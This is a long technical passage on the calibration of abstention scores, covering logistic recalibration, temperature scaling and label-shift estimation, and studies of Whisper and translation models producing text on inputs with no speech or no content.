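The slope in this regression is the recalibration slope. Under the straight-line model it equals 1/a and the intercept equals −c/a, so the regression removes both errors. Mattei and Loureiro trace the slope to a calibration test that the statistician D. R. Cox proposed in 1958. A calibrated margin would give a slope of 1. Cox said that probabilities with a slope between 0 and 1 "vary too much", and that those with a slope above 1 are right in their general pattern but not varied enough. Medical researchers still use versions of his test. The recalibration slope is measured across the examples of a single model, whereas the training log-odds slope is measured across models trained on different mixes.

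Logistic recalibration is called Platt scaling in machine learning. Bias-corrected temperature scaling extends it to many classes by dividing all the scores by the same number and adding a constant for each class. With two classes, the two methods are the same.

Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the margin rises, so it can also remove curved distortions. However, it needs more data and gives the same probability to all the inputs on a step. If the 30 labelled clips with the highest margins are all empty, it gives that region a probability of exactly 1. The log-odds are then infinite, and no correction for a new prior can lower them.

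| Repair | What it fits | Removes a scale error | Removes an offset | Removes a curved distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One divisor | Yes, if there is no offset | No | No |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | One divisor, one constant per class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logistic recalibration | Slope and intercept | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing step function | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough data |

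Ferrer reports that a scale plus constants does an excellent job in most situations she has encountered, and that more elaborate methods usually add little.

The condition in the table's first row matters. On data where half the clips are empty, the earlier recogniser had calibrated probabilities of 80% and 20%. Adding an offset of 1 to its margins changes these to 92% and 40%. The margins have no scale error, but temperature scaling still fits a divisor of about 1.45 as the best available compromise, which gives 84% and 43%. The higher probability is closer to the correct value, but the lower one is still more than twice what it should be, and the margins now have a scale error. Logistic recalibration fits a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, which recovers 80% and 20%.

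### A miscalibrated margin also spoils the estimate of the prior

The examples so far assumed that the new prior was known. If it has to be estimated from unlabelled data, a scale error can distort the estimate as well as the correction. At the new site, that recogniser gave its higher output for 230 of 1,000 clips, and expectation-maximisation correctly estimated that 5% of the clips were empty. If a = 2, the recogniser outputs 94% and 6% instead of 80% and 20%. It abstains on the same clips as before, but expectation-maximisation now estimates that 19.4% of the clips are empty.

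The correction from 50% to 19.4% is too small to change any decision. The recogniser still abstains on all 230 clips, 190 of which contain speech. It also misses 10 empty clips, for a total of 200 errors. Never abstaining would produce 50 errors. With a = 0.5, the estimate falls to zero and the recogniser stops abstaining. The confusion-matrix method gives 5% in both cases because it uses only the recogniser's decisions.

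An offset can be even worse. With c = 1, the recogniser's average output at the old site is 66%, although half the clips are empty. If expectation-maximisation starts from the true share of 50% and runs on data from this same site, it treats the gap as a prior shift and raises its estimate every round until it reaches 100%.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, tested how much this matters for real networks. In one experiment they trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They calibrated each network on 8,000 labelled images and then ran expectation-maximisation on 8,000 test images with a new, randomly drawn class mix. They repeated this ten times per network and measured the squared error in the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old one. The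 table gives median results for the strongest shifts, along with expected calibration error. This is the usual measure of calibration, the average gap between a network's confidence in its chosen class and its accuracy.

| Calibration method | Squared error of the ratios (thousandths) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 2.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 1.0% |
| A separate scale per class, no constants | 0.75 | 0.9% |
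| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 0.9% |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but only an eighth of the error in the ratios. A confusion-matrix method with no calibration had an error of 1.25 on the same scale, which is lower than expectation-maximisation with temperature scaling but higher than expectation-maximisation with the added constants. The usual calibration measure barely distinguishes the last three rows because it covers only the winning class, while estimating a prior requires the probabilities of all the classes.

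Temperature scaling worked better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and on which the uncalibrated networks were far more overconfident, with a calibration error of 20%. In the largest samples, it cut the error in the ratios from 1.72 to 0.30, and adding the constants lowered it further to 0.12. Adapting to the new mix then raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points with either method. This fits the straight-line model, in which a divisor removes most of the error when the scale is the main problem.

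The most extreme result came from a network that graded photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Healthy eyes made up 73% of the original data, and Alexandari and colleagues changed that share to 50% or 90%. When they used temperature scaling and counted the original class shares from the labels, adaptation lowered accuracy by 64 to 92 percentage points. As in the recogniser example, the cause was a mismatch between the counted shares and the average predicted probabilities. They prove that, with no shift and enough data, expectation-maximisation leaves the prior unchanged only if it starts from the average prediction. Starting there instead of from the counted shares turned the loss into a gain of about 2 points.

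With bias-corrected temperature scaling, the gain was about 4 points regardless of the starting point. This follows from the mathematics, because fitting a constant for each class by cross-entropy forces the average prediction for that class to equal its share of the labelled data. The calibration step in an abstaining system should therefore include a constant for the abstain output as well as a divisor, even if a chart of confidence against accuracy already looks good.

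### What later work found

Later studies support the need for constants more firmly than the use of expectation-maximisation. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) included calibration among the conditions under which the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true prior. Alexandari and colleagues cite that study as independent confirmation of their method. Sipka and colleagues, who prefer their own repaired confusion-matrix method, also regard temperature scaling alone as unsuitable for adapting to a new prior.

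Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with different networks and without reusing test images. On MNIST under strong shifts, with 1,500 labelled images for calibration, the error of expectation-maximisation was 2.99 thousandths without calibration, 3.50 with temperature scaling and 0.30 with the added constants. Their own method, which in theory needs only a weaker form of calibration, depended on the constants just as much. Its error was 3.74 without them and 0.28 with them. Under mild shifts, the choice of calibration made little difference. With the same number of labelled images, the error of expectation-maximisation was 0.74 with temperature scaling and 0.65 with the constants.

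Zhang and colleagues disagree with Alexandari and colleagues on one detail, which class shares to divide by when turning estimates into ratios. If the network was uncalibrated or had only a simple calibration, Zhang and colleagues got better results with the shares counted from the labels than with the average predictions. If the calibration includes a constant for each class, the two sets of shares are the same, so the choice doesn't matter.

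They also found that a good estimate of the prior did not reliably produce a better classifier. Under their strongest shifts, adapting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly, but the share of each class that the classifier recognised, averaged across classes, fell markedly. Part of this drop reflects the trade-off in the 50%-to-5% example, where the right correction also caused more missed abstentions.

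## The end-of-output score in speech recognisers and translators

Whisper's abstain margin depends on the score of the token that ends the transcript, so the simplest way to move its threshold is to add a constant to that score. Borodin and colleagues did this to several speech recognisers and translation systems and measured the resulting gains and losses.

In these encoder-decoder systems, an encoder turns the input into a series of vectors, and a decoder writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the decoder scores every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the output so far. The system abstains when the null token scores highest at the first position.

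Adding a constant β to the null token's score moves the threshold from zero to −β, so the system then abstains when

margin > −β.

The recogniser's margin in the first example was −0.9, so any β above 0.9 would have produced an empty transcript. The bias β multiplies the odds of the null token against any other token by e^β, or about 148 when β = 5. It can correct for a new prior if the margin is calibrated, but otherwise it is just a threshold to tune.

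The null token also ends every ordinary transcript, and the bias raises its score at every position. The bias can therefore cut a transcript short after a few words as well as stop it from starting, and the margins at the first position don't show this early cutoff.

### A decoding rule that forbids abstention

The margin has no effect where the decoding settings forbid the end token. Many people run Whisper through Hugging Face's Transformers software library. In the Hugging Face forum thread *When using Whisper, pipeline notifies that generation_config default values have been modified*, a user quotes the default settings for Whisper-small. Under these settings, the first token cannot be a space or the end token, so Whisper cannot abstain by ending the transcript immediately, however high the end token scores.

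Borodin and colleagues saw the effect when they fine-tuned the smallest Whisper model to stay silent on noise. With the rule on, the share of non-speech clips that produced text rose from 89% to 100%. That result alone would suggest that the training had failed. Removing the rule didn't change how often the unmodified models produced text, so the rule doesn't explain their failure in these tests. But it can block any repair that works through the end token, so the team switched it off in all their comparisons.

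A fault in fine-tuning can also look like a calibration problem. A silent clip has one target token, while a speech clip has about forty. If the loss is averaged over tokens, the silent clips contribute only about 2% of it, and after 400 training steps the end token's probability on noise had barely moved. Averaging the loss within each clip before averaging across clips fixes this.

### Whisper on clips without speech

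The main test set has 630 clips without speech and 430 with speech. The non-speech clips contain silence, room tone, noise, everyday sounds and instrumental music. Some of the speech is noisy, time-stretched or has several people talking at once. Borodin and colleagues ran 15 speech recognisers, six of them Whisper models, on the non-speech clips. They count a missed abstention when any letter remains in the output after they strip punctuation, digits and tags such as "[music]".

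| Whisper model | Non-speech clips that produce text | AUROC of the end-token score | First-position margin on clips that produce text |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 94.9% | 0.977 | −6.4 |
| base | 99.7% | 0.840 | −6.2 |
| small | 96.2% | 0.835 | −7.8 |
| medium | 86.8% | 0.728 | −8.0 |
| turbo | 74.3% | 0.995 | −4.6 |
| large-v3 | 77.0% | 0.999 | −4.9 |

Large-v3 is the clearest case of a good score with a bad threshold. Its end-token score separates clips with speech from clips without speech almost perfectly, yet the model still writes text for three quarters of the clips without speech.

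The rates depend heavily on the test. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, got text from 40.3% of 301,317 runs on non-speech audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) attributes this figure to large-v3. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report 86.9% for large-v3 and 72.6% for small, which reverses the order in the table. Prior shift can't explain these differences, since it leaves the missed-abstention rate unchanged. The sounds, clip lengths, decoding settings or way of counting must differ. Barański and colleagues found that both short and long clips produced more invented text.

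With a bias of 5, Whisper-small wrote text on 24.3% of the non-speech clips instead of 96.2%, but it also returned nothing for 7.4% of the speech clips, up from none. Overall, the bias cut errors from 606 to about 185 on the 1,060 test clips, 59% of which contain no speech. If only 5% contained no speech and the error rates for each type of clip stayed the same, the bias would raise the overall error rate from 4.8% to 8.2%. If both kinds of error count equally, the bias helps only when more than about 9% of clips contain no speech.

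The problem varied with design among the other nine recognisers. Canary-1B and OWSM v3.1, which are encoder-decoder models like Whisper, wrote text on 77.5% and 92.7% of the non-speech clips. The other seven align their output to the audio step by step and can output a "blank" at each step. They wrote text on 1.9% to 61.4% of the clips, usually short fragments instead of fluent sentences.

### Whisper's no-speech score and external detectors

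Whisper also has a separate no-speech token. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, explains that the decoder normally begins by naming the language, but was trained to output the no-speech token there instead when a segment contains no speech. An engineer can read this token's probability at that position and discard the transcript if it is high.

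Borodin and colleagues compared this score with other detectors on the same clips. They set each detector's threshold to reject at most 10% of the speech clips.

| Method, Whisper-small | Non-speech clips that produce text | Speech clips rejected or left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Bias of 5 on the end token | 24.3% | 7.4% |
| Threshold on the end-token margin | 89.8% | at most 10% |
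| Whisper's no-speech score | 4.3% | at most 10% |
| FireRedVAD, an external voice detector | 1.3% | at most 10% |
| Logistic regression on the decoder's internal state | 0.0% | at most 10% |

The no-speech score and the external detector both did much better than the bias. Whisper therefore already produces a useful abstention score, but not at the position where the transcript would end. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech score was not enough by itself and combined a threshold of 0.6 on it with a threshold on the average log-probability of the transcript. That rule lowered the average word error rate (the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) on seven sets of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. This result is hard to compare with that of Borodin and colleagues, because Radford and colleagues used one fixed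 rule on long recordings, whereas Borodin and colleagues chose a threshold on the same short clips for which they reported results.

Two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. At the first position, a bias of 5 is the same rule as a threshold of −5 on the margin. That threshold should leave text on 24.3% of the clips and satisfy the 10% limit, so the best threshold should do at least as well, but the table reports 89.8% for it, possibly because the bias also acts at later positions. Whisper might begin with a bracket or a musical note and then stop, which would count as an empty transcript because it contains no letters. If so, the first-position margin does not fully describe the bias's effect, even for Whisper.

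For long recordings, a detector works best when it is used to select the audio the recogniser receives. On 40 recordings with gaps between stretches of speech, Whisper-turbo produced 62.0 words per minute of gap. Extracting each stretch of speech with the detector and transcribing it separately reduced this to 4.7 and lowered the word error rate from 7.4% to 4.5%. Muting the gaps but leaving the recordings whole raised the output in the gaps to 81.2 words per minute and the word error rate to 16.0%.

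### Predicting the errors from first-position margins

If the bias matters only at the first position, one run that logs the margin of every test input is enough to compute the error rates at any β. The missed-abstention rate is the share of message-free inputs with margins at or below −β. The false-abstention rate is the share of the other inputs with margins above −β.

Suppose four empty clips have margins of −2, −4, −5 and −7, and four speech clips have margins of −6, −9, −11 and −12. The logged margins predict these error rates:

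| β | Missed abstentions | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 6.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | 0% | 25% |

The two rates are equal at β = 6.5. Borodin and colleagues use the term error-balance point for the tested value of β at which the two rates are closest. This point is the best threshold only if the two kinds of error are equally serious and the margins of the two classes are roughly mirror images. In this example, β = 5.5 produces fewer errors.

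The predicted and measured balance points were compared for four systems. The recognisers Canary-1B and OWSM v3.1 were tested on 150 non-speech clips and 60 speech clips. For the translators NLLB-200 and MarianMT, the message-free inputs were empty strings, spaces, punctuation and random characters.

| System | AUROC of the first-position margin | Predicted balance point | Measured balance point |
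|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | 1.000 | 8 | 8 |
| OWSM v3.1 | 0.998 | 10 | 9 |
| NLLB-200 | 0.999 | 3.5 | 6 |
| MarianMT | 0.911 | 9.5 | 3 |

The prediction was correct for the recognisers, but the bias affected their word error rates very differently. At β = 8, Canary wrote text on none of the non-speech clips, down from 79.3%, and its word error rate fell from 7.02% to 6.94%. OWSM's word error rate rose as its invented text decreased. At β = 8 it still wrote text on 16.7% of the non-speech clips, and its word error rate was 9.4%, up from 8.2% without the bias. These figures were 4.7% and 12.8% at β = 9, and 1.3% and 20.9% at β = 10. At β = 11 OWSM no longer invented text, but its word error rate was 48.8%.

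The agreement between predicted and measured errors shows that, for these two recognisers, most of the effect of the bias comes from the first position. It is not evidence that their margins are calibrated, because the prediction assumes only that the decoder picks the token with the highest score, and it works equally well for margins on any scale. It is also not a forecast for new data, since the margins and the measured errors came from the same clips.

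### Why the prediction fails for translators

By the same reasoning, a miscalibrated end token can't fully explain the failure in translation, because the prediction never treats a margin as a probability. Something other than the first-position margin must affect the measured errors.

For MarianMT, the most likely cause is how missed abstentions are counted. Its average first-position margin on message-free inputs is below zero, which suggests it would write something for many of them. Yet only 7.0% of its outputs contained letters, even without a bias. A translator that receives "..." can return "...", which is a missed abstention by the margin but not by the letter count. The measured missed-abstention rate therefore starts low, and a small bias is enough to balance it against the false abstentions.

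That explanation doesn't work for NLLB-200, where the measured balance point was higher than predicted. Its two classes of margin barely overlap, so both predicted error rates are probably close to zero over a range of biases. A few unusual inputs could therefore move the balance point a long way.

The bias also damages translations without emptying them, and counting only empty outputs would miss nearly all of this harm. On ordinary news sentences, NLLB-200 returned some text for every sentence at β = 0, 6 and 8, but the length of its translations relative to the references fell from 91% to 82% and then 54%. COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell from 83.4 to 80.9 and then 70.3. At β = 10, MarianMT still returned some text for 87% of sentences, but the average relative length was down to 8%.

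Research on ordinary translation gives a reason for these shortened outputs. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, tested six pretrained translators and found that the end token was much worse calibrated than other tokens. In one of them, only 60% of the end tokens with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 were correct. The five systems with an older, recurrent design gave the end token too high a probability, while the one Transformer gave it too low a probability. (A Transformer is the kind of network that Whisper and most current translators use.)

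Kumar and Sarawagi propose a repair that lowers the end token's score while the decoder has attended to only a small part of the source sentence, and relaxes as it covers more. This suits sentences that need a full translation, but at the first position the decoder has covered little of any source longer than a few tokens, so the repair also lowers the end score for a message-free input, which would need it raised. A single constant cannot lower the score for full sentences and raise it for message-free inputs. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, add that translators tend to be underconfident in their low-confidence predictions, whereas classifiers are typically overconfident, so a single scale may not suit all the tokens either.

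The search method also matters. A greedy decoder takes the best token at each position, but a translator can also compare whole sentences by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the output with the highest total. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the highest-scoring German translation was the empty one. Greedy search and the usual approximate search didn't return an empty translation for any of them.

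Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, show how this happens with a 20-word example. The correct translation has an average log-probability of −0.51 per word, for a total of −10.2. The empty translation contains only the end token, with a log-probability of −9.41, so it scores higher. Yet the end token has a probability of less than 0.01% at the first position. If the first word has the average score of −0.51, the first-position margin is −8.9, while the margin between the two complete outputs is about +0.8. The translator is therefore far from abstaining under greedy search but already abstains under exact search. Borodin and colleagues did not test approximate search over whole sentences, so this is not an established cause of their mismatches. Still, the example shows that a bias chosen for one search method may be badly wrong for another.

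### Fabricated words against deleted words

Nearly all the results so far come from clips that the researchers looked at while developing their methods. For one test, Borodin and colleagues fixed the methods and the cost formula before running Whisper-small once on 300 new non-speech clips and 300 speech clips. None of the recordings or speakers appeared in the data they had used for fitting or selection. The speech included clean, noisy and accented recordings.

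They tested two biases and two methods that change the end token's weights. A token's score is the decoder's internal state multiplied by that token's list of weights, which has 768 entries in Whisper-small. One method retrains the end token's weights on an equal mix of silent and speech clips. The other, which they call a graft, uses logistic regression to find the direction in the decoder's state that best separates non-speech from speech, and adds a multiple of it to the weights. Unlike a constant bias, both methods can raise the end score more for some inputs than for others.

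The loss is F + κD, where F is the number of fabricated words per minute of non-speech audio, D is the number of deleted words per minute of speech, and κ is the weight on deletions.

| Method | F | D | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.5 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 34.1 | **35.7** | **40.4** | **48.3** |
| Bias of 5 | 10.1 | 17.6 | **18.9** | **27.7** | 45.3 | 98.0 | 185.7 |
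| Bias of 6 | 6.4 | 34.6 | 23.7 | 41.0 | 75.8 | 179.9 | 353.6 |
| Retrained end-token weights | 4.3 | 33.0 | 20.8 | 37.3 | 70.4 | 169.5 | 334.8 |
| Graft | 35.4 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 52.8 | 70.1 | 122.1 | 208.8 |

A bias of 5 gives the lowest weighted error at κ = 0.5 and 1, and the unmodified model does from κ = 2 upwards. Based on the figures in the table, the two are equal at κ ≈ 1.4, because the bias removes 22.4 fabricated words per minute but adds 16.0 deletions. The retrained weights would be best only if κ were below about 0.4.

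The weight κ combines how much audio of each kind there is with how harmful each kind of error is:

κ = (minutes of speech / minutes of non-speech) × (harm of a deleted word / harm of a fabricated word).

If the two harms are equal, a κ of 1.4 corresponds to audio that is 42% non-speech. In a service where 5% of the audio contains no speech, κ would be 19 and unmodified Whisper would be better. To justify the bias there, a fabricated word would have to be about 14 times as harmful as a deleted one. That is possible in a medical record, but someone has to make the judgment. The break-even share of 42% is much higher than the 9% from the earlier clip counts because this test uses different clips and counts words, including those lost from shortened transcripts.

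On the development clips, the graft left no invented text, though it emptied the transcripts of 35.6% of the clips containing speech. It failed badly on the new clips in the frozen set, where it invented more words than the unmodified model and deleted more than ten times as many real ones. The new sounds came from the same kinds of source as the old ones, so even a modest change of data can undo a repair that removed all invented text from the clips used to tune it.

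The retrained weights worked better, cutting the share of non-speech clips that produced text from 91.7% to 3.3%. But they also produced no text for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 42.7% of speech clips with heavy noise and 38.7% of clips with accented speech. Borodin and colleagues recommend against using them on long recordings or where losing speech is worse than inventing it. On the recordings with gaps, similar retraining of Whisper-turbo reduced invented words but nearly tripled the word error rate, to 21.1%.

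The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers did not estimate the uncertainty in the costs, so the small difference between 18.9 and 20.8 at κ = 0.5 may be chance. They didn't run the no-speech score or the voice detector on the frozen clips, and the spontaneous speech they had planned to include was unavailable. They also did not release their code, retrained weights or individual outputs with the paper, so outsiders cannot yet confirm that they fixed the methods before running the test.

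### Could a low training share explain the margins?

Whisper-small's first-position margin is about −7.8 on the non-speech clips where it writes text. Prior shift would explain such a low value if immediate endings were very rare in its training data. The calculation below shows how rare they would have to be. It uses the margins that Borodin and colleagues published, but the calculation is not theirs.

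Assume that the margin is calibrated, so that it equals the log likelihood ratio plus logit(π_train). A clip without speech should be at least as probable among the training examples that call for silence as among the others. If so, its likelihood ratio is no lower than 1 and the logarithm is no lower than zero. Then

logit(π_train) ≤ −7.8, which gives π_train ≤ 0.0004, or 0.04%.

If the likelihood ratio were 10, as it is for the humming clip, the limit would be 0.004%. The margin counts only the best word, and allowing for the others would lower the limit further. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.2% for Whisper-base, 0.03% for medium and 1.0% for turbo.

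A share as small as 0.04% is possible. Whisper's original training set contained 680,000 hours of audio in 30-second segments, or about 82 million segments, and 0.04% of that is about 33,000. Radford and colleagues included segments without speech but sampled them less often than the rest, and they don't report the resulting share. Non-speech was therefore rarer in training than in the raw audio, which is consistent with prior shift, but the size of the shift is unknown.

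The training format also makes the comparison harder. For a segment without speech, the training target had the no-speech token in place of the language token. Borodin and colleagues measured the end-token margin later in the sequence, after fixing the language and task. Whisper's training data may contain almost no immediate endings in that context, however much silence it includes, so the share that matters for this margin could be far smaller than the share of silent segments, or even zero.

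In practice, a training share of zero produces a finite margin. Shi and colleagues removed every pair with an empty side from their English-German training data, yet the end token still had a log-probability of about −9 at the first position, which would correspond to a training share of roughly 0.01%. They attribute the excess to using one end token for sentences of every length, so that learning to end long sentences also raises the token's probability at the first position. When they gave each sentence length its own end token and kept the training sentences the same, the log-probability fell to between −20 and −31 across four translation directions.

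Even for Whisper itself, a single margin can't separate the possible causes. Suppose the true training share was 5%, which has log-odds of −2.94. Each of these explanations produces a margin of −7.8:

| Explanation | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Wrong offset | The likelihood ratio is 1 and the margin is too low by 4.9 |
| Wrong scale | The likelihood ratio is 1 and the margin is 2.65 times the true log-odds |
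| Changed inputs | The margin is calibrated, but the clip is about 130 times as probable among training speech as among training silence |

The changed-inputs explanation drops the assumption about the likelihood ratio, and some results suggest it is unsafe. Whisper-medium wrote nothing on any of the 80 clips of silence and room tone but wrote text on 98% to 100% of the clips of noise, everyday sounds and music. If the training segments without speech were mostly quiet, a recording of a busy street could resemble speech with a noisy background more than it resembles an empty segment. But a low prior would also affect noise more than silence, so this pattern is only suggestive.

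The failure rate also depends on the language setting. The unmodified Whisper-small wrote text on 18% of non-speech clips when set to French, and on 100% when set to Russian, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. No single constant can be right for all these settings. Prior shift could still contribute if the training share differed between languages, but then each language would need its own correction.

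Borodin and colleagues therefore treat prior shift as a possible explanation of the margins and do not claim that it caused the unmodified models to fail. To test how the training share affects the margin, they needed models whose training share was known, so they also retrained the end token's weights on seven mixes of speech and non-speech.

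## The slope of the learned margin against the training log-odds

Bayes' rule determines how much a calibrated margin should move when the share p of training examples that call for abstention changes. To test whether a margin moves by that amount, an experimenter trains the same abstention score several times with different values of p and measures the margin on the same inputs after each run. Regressing the average margin on logit(p) gives the training log-odds slope, which is 1 for calibrated margins. For example, going from p = 20% to p = 50% raises logit(p) by 1.39, so a calibrated margin should also rise by 1.39.

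### Why a calibrated margin has a slope of 1

Consider all the training examples that look like a given input x, and suppose that a fraction q of them call for abstention. If the model gives abstention a probability s, its average cross-entropy on these examples is

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s).

This is lowest at s = q, so a model that reaches the lowest possible loss outputs q. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of q in a training set with share p are the log likelihood ratio plus logit(p). At the optimum, therefore,

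margin at share p = log likelihood ratio of x + logit(p).

The likelihood ratio does not depend on p, so its average log is constant if the inputs stay the same. That constant is the intercept of the line, and the slope on logit(p) is 1. A text generator's margin has an extra term for how the probability is divided among the words. This term is also part of the intercept, as long as p doesn't change the words' relative probabilities.

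Alsulaimawi proves that the true class probabilities yield the same likelihood ratio at any training mix. A network can reproduce this result only if it is flexible enough to represent those probabilities and the method of changing the mix preserves the distribution of inputs within each class. Randomly dropping examples preserves it on average, but SMOTE does not, because it creates synthetic examples by interpolating between real ones.

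Medical statisticians rely on the same result. A case-control study of a rare disease may recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people, although only 1% of the population is ill. Prentice and Pyke showed in 1979 that ordinary logistic regression on such a sample still estimates the effect of each risk factor correctly and gets only the intercept wrong. In this example, the intercept is too high by logit(0.5) − logit(0.01), or 4.60. In 2001, King and Zeng described the correction for political scientists who study rare events such as wars. It subtracts the log-odds of the sample share from the intercept and adds the log-odds of the population share. Both results assume that the logistic model is right. If the true relationship is curved, the estimated effects can also change with the share of patients in the sample.

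### A worked regression on five shares

Borodin and colleagues first ran the test on Whisper-small at five proportions of non-speech clips. They retrained only the end token's weights and measured the margin at the first position.

| Share p | logit(p) | Measured margin | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 12.67 | 13.20 |
| 35% | −0.62 | 14.98 | 13.96 |
| 50% | 0 | 14.46 | 14.57 |
| 65% | +0.62 | 14.63 | 15.18 |
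| 80% | +1.39 | 16.10 | 15.93 |

The values of logit(p) average zero, so the least-squares slope is the sum of logit(p) × margin (4.54) divided by the sum of logit(p)² (4.61). The result, 0.98, is almost exactly the predicted value. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 2.09, so these five points cannot rule out a margin that does not depend on the training share, or one that responds twice as strongly as predicted. The estimate also depends heavily on the run at 20%, without which the slope would be 0.57.

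The size of the change to the end token's weights stayed between 0.35 and 0.38 at all five shares and was smallest at 80%, where the margin was highest. The higher margins therefore did not come from larger changes to the weights.

The intercept is harder to reconcile with a calibrated margin. A log likelihood ratio of 14.57 would mean that the clips are about two million times as probable among non-speech as among speech. No one could estimate such a ratio by counting clips in an ordinary training set. So the slope can be near 1 even when the margins are far too large to be estimates of the log-odds.

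### The sweep over six sizes of Whisper

The larger experiment used all six Whisper models and seven shares of non-speech, from 10% to 90%. The last column of the table gives the amount to subtract from the margin when the share of non-speech falls from 50% to 5%, assuming the slope equals the margin's scale a. The textbook amount is 2.94.

| Whisper model | Slope | 95% interval | Amount to subtract |
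|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 0.96 | 0.41 to 1.50 | 2.8 |
| base | 0.80 | 0.52 to 1.08 | 2.4 |
| small | 1.05 | 0.65 to 1.45 | 3.1 |
| medium | 1.53 | 1.01 to 2.06 | 4.5 |
| turbo | 1.89 | 1.25 to 2.52 | 5.6 |
| large-v3 | 1.69 | 1.18 to 2.21 | 5.0 |
| All six combined | 1.29 | 0.94 to 1.65 | 3.8 |

All six slopes are positive and their intervals exclude zero, so the training share clearly affects the learned margin. It is less clear whether the slope is 1, as predicted. The intervals for the three larger models exclude 1, but none of these differences is statistically significant after correction for testing six models.

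Failing to find a difference from 1 is not evidence that the slope equals 1, so Borodin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data confine the slope to a prespecified band of 0.8 to 1.2. The combined slope failed this test because its interval reaches 1.65.

The combined figure comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that each Whisper model has its own true slope and estimates the average of those slopes. I², the share of the variation among the estimates that sampling error doesn't explain, is 84%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. The paper doesn't report a prediction interval, but a standard one calculated from its figures runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 for the slope of a seventh comparable model.

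Larger models seem to have steeper slopes. The estimated trend is 0.214 per step in size, with a p-value of 0.118, so Borodin and colleagues do not regard it as established. With only six models, the p-value depends on the method, and more models would be needed to settle the question. Fitting an unweighted straight line to the slopes gives almost the same trend, 0.211, but a p-value of about 0.016. The published test appears to treat all the variation between models as noise, including the part that the trend explains.

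The paper reports 18 runs through the seven shares, or 126 trainings. It also lists five random seeds for each of three models and three seeds for each of the others, which would make 24 runs and 168 trainings. Outsiders cannot tell which count is right until the researchers release their logs.

### How to read the slope

In the straight-line model of miscalibration, with scale a and offset c, suppose that a and c stay the same from one training run to the next. Changing the share p then moves the margin by a times the change in logit(p), so the slope is a. The textbook correction for a new prior is right when the slope is 1, too large when the slope is less than 1, and too small when it is greater than 1.

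A slope of 0 makes no sense in this model, because a = 0 would give every input the same margin. If the score still ranks inputs well, a slope of 0 suggests that the training procedure did not account for how common each class was.

The scale affects the earlier attempt to infer Whisper's original training share from its margins. Treating Whisper-turbo's margin of −4.6 as calibrated put the share of immediate endings at no more than 1.0%. If the unmodified model instead has no offset and the same scale as the retrained one, 1.89, dividing the margin by the scale gives log-odds of −2.43, and the limit rises to about 8%. But there is no evidence that retraining the end token's weights preserves the original scale, so the sweep doesn't show which limit is closer to the truth.

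The slope also can't be used to detect an offset c that is the same at every share, because c goes into the intercept along with the average log likelihood ratio. For example, a model whose margins are all 5 too high has the same slope as a calibrated one.

Even a slope of exactly 1 does not show that the rest of the margin is a log likelihood ratio, because any score plus logit(p) has a slope of 1. For example, a sweep over training shares would find the predicted slope for a margin equal to logit(p) plus three times the log likelihood ratio. At a site where 5% of clips are empty, the true log-odds for the humming clip are 2.30 − 2.94, or −0.64, so the system should transcribe it. The faulty margin is 6.91 − 2.94, or 3.96, so the system returns nothing.

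The recalibration slope can expose this fault. Under the straight-line model it equals 1/a, so the two slopes should multiply to 1.

| Margin | Training log-odds slope | Recalibration slope | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| True log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × true log-odds + 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 × log likelihood ratio + logit(p) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The straight-line model predicts a recalibration slope of 1/1.89, or 0.53, for Whisper-turbo and 1.25 for Whisper-base. The published results include only the training log-odds slopes. Measuring the recalibration slopes would require held-out clips on which the margins of the two classes overlap, because the regression has no finite slope if the margin separates the classes perfectly.

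### Loss weights as a hidden prior

Some offsets come from weighting the classes in the loss. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) states the general rule that weighting each class's loss by the ratio of its new share to its old one is the same as training on data with the new shares.

A loss can contain such a weight without anyone having chosen it, as with the averaging within each clip that Borodin and colleagues used for Whisper. One can calculate the size of the resulting offset, although the paper does not.

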